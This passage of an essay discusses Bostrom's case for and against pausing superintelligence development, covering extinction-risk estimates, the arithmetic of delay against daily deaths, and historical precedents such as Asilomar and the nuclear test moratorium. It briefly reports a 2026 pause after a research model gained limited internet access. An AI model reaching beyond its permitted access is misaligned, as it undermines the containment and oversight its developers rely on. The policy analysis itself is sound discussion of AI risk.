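Responsibility might matter more, because an official who approves an AI launch that fails has helped to kill everyone, while one who postpones it will rarely be blamed for the 175,000 people who die that day. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay, and thinks the danger of such delay is greatest if one company, or an international body with broad powers, controls the launch date.

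Some supporters of a pause say it should end when there is a global consensus that AI is safe, or that the risk is worth taking. This would protect people from a reckless launch, but a few governments might prolong the pause indefinitely. Requiring a new decision every few years, with reasons for any extension, would make it harder to postpone a launch out of habit.

### What anyone knows about the risk

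The best launch date depends mostly on how dangerous a launch would be now and on how quickly delay reduces the danger. Published estimates of the current danger range from 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, to Irving's figure of about 50%. One reader of Bostrom's paper put the risk well above 50% and thought any figure below 15% was clearly a mistake.

Most of these numbers are estimates of the chance of disaster after whatever safety work people do before a launch. The input to the models should be the chance of disaster if someone launched a superintelligence today, which could be much higher.

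The rate at which the risk would fall is even harder to estimate, because nobody can launch a superintelligence twice and compare the results. Bostrom tries values from no progress at all to a 99% fall in risk each year. For waiting to beat an immediate launch at today's death rate of 0.76%, the risk has to fall by about 12% a year if it is now 5%, 4% if it is now 15%, and only 0.6% if it is now 50%. People who think the risk is low therefore need a more precise estimate of this rate to justify some delay than people who think it is high.

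Real pauses provide a little evidence. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed without live internet access. About 1.9 million people died worldwide during those eleven days. If the pause delayed a cure for ageing by eleven days, it was worthwhile for existing people as long as it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 4,300. The actual delay was probably shorter, because other companies kept working.

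The pause shows that a leading company can stop, fix a specific problem, and start again. We can't infer from it how much safer a superintelligence would be after another year of research. Better containment, for example, could prevent accidents during testing without making an AI's goals any safer after launch.

### How pauses fail and how they work

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve bad rules, which might delay useful products and make companies spend time on paperwork that does nothing about the real danger. Enforcing a ban might also push governments towards totalitarianism.

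Other risks of seeking a pause are political. If people call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, the public will take the next warning less seriously. A campaign could radicalise some of its supporters and unite AI companies against safety researchers. Talk of how powerful the technology is could intensify competition between countries, and states that signed an agreement might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. A pause could cause a recession, and people who expect less from the future may fight harder over what they have. During a pause, everyone would also remain exposed to existing AI and to other dangers that a better system might reduce.

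One reader answered that most of this list describes pauses that fail. A successful pause, the reader argued, would also halt progress in chips and algorithms, so there would be no sudden leap at the end. The reader added that the economy prospered before advanced AI and could prosper without it again, and that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, so they could control large data centres too.

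The comparison with nuclear material is a good answer to the fear of totalitarianism, at least while dangerous AI needs huge data centres. It would be less reassuring if better algorithms let people build such systems on ordinary computers. The rest of the reply depends on a pause succeeding, but a government can only attempt one, so it has to consider how likely the attempt is to fail and how bad failure would be.

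Past pauses on potentially dangerous technologies have had mixed results. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on safety rules, and the research went ahead. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Even so, the three countries signed a treaty in 1963 that banned all but underground nuclear tests.

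AI today looks more like the nuclear case than the biological one, because rival countries and companies have much to gain by being first. The biologists were a small community with little money at stake and a clear idea of what would let them resume their work. In March 2023, an open letter with thousands of signatures asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, but none of the leading companies did. Concern about AI has not faded since then, so an unsuccessful call for a pause doesn't always discredit the people who make it. Bostrom accepts that such calls can also help by attracting money to safety research.

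He considers a limited agreement between the United States and China more practical than a permanent ban. If the two countries were level and both about to build dangerous systems, neither could safely stop alone, but both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. He thinks that, in theory, it might be even better to allow a launch only once a system met agreed safety standards, but he expects regulators would find it difficult to define those standards precisely enough to apply them.
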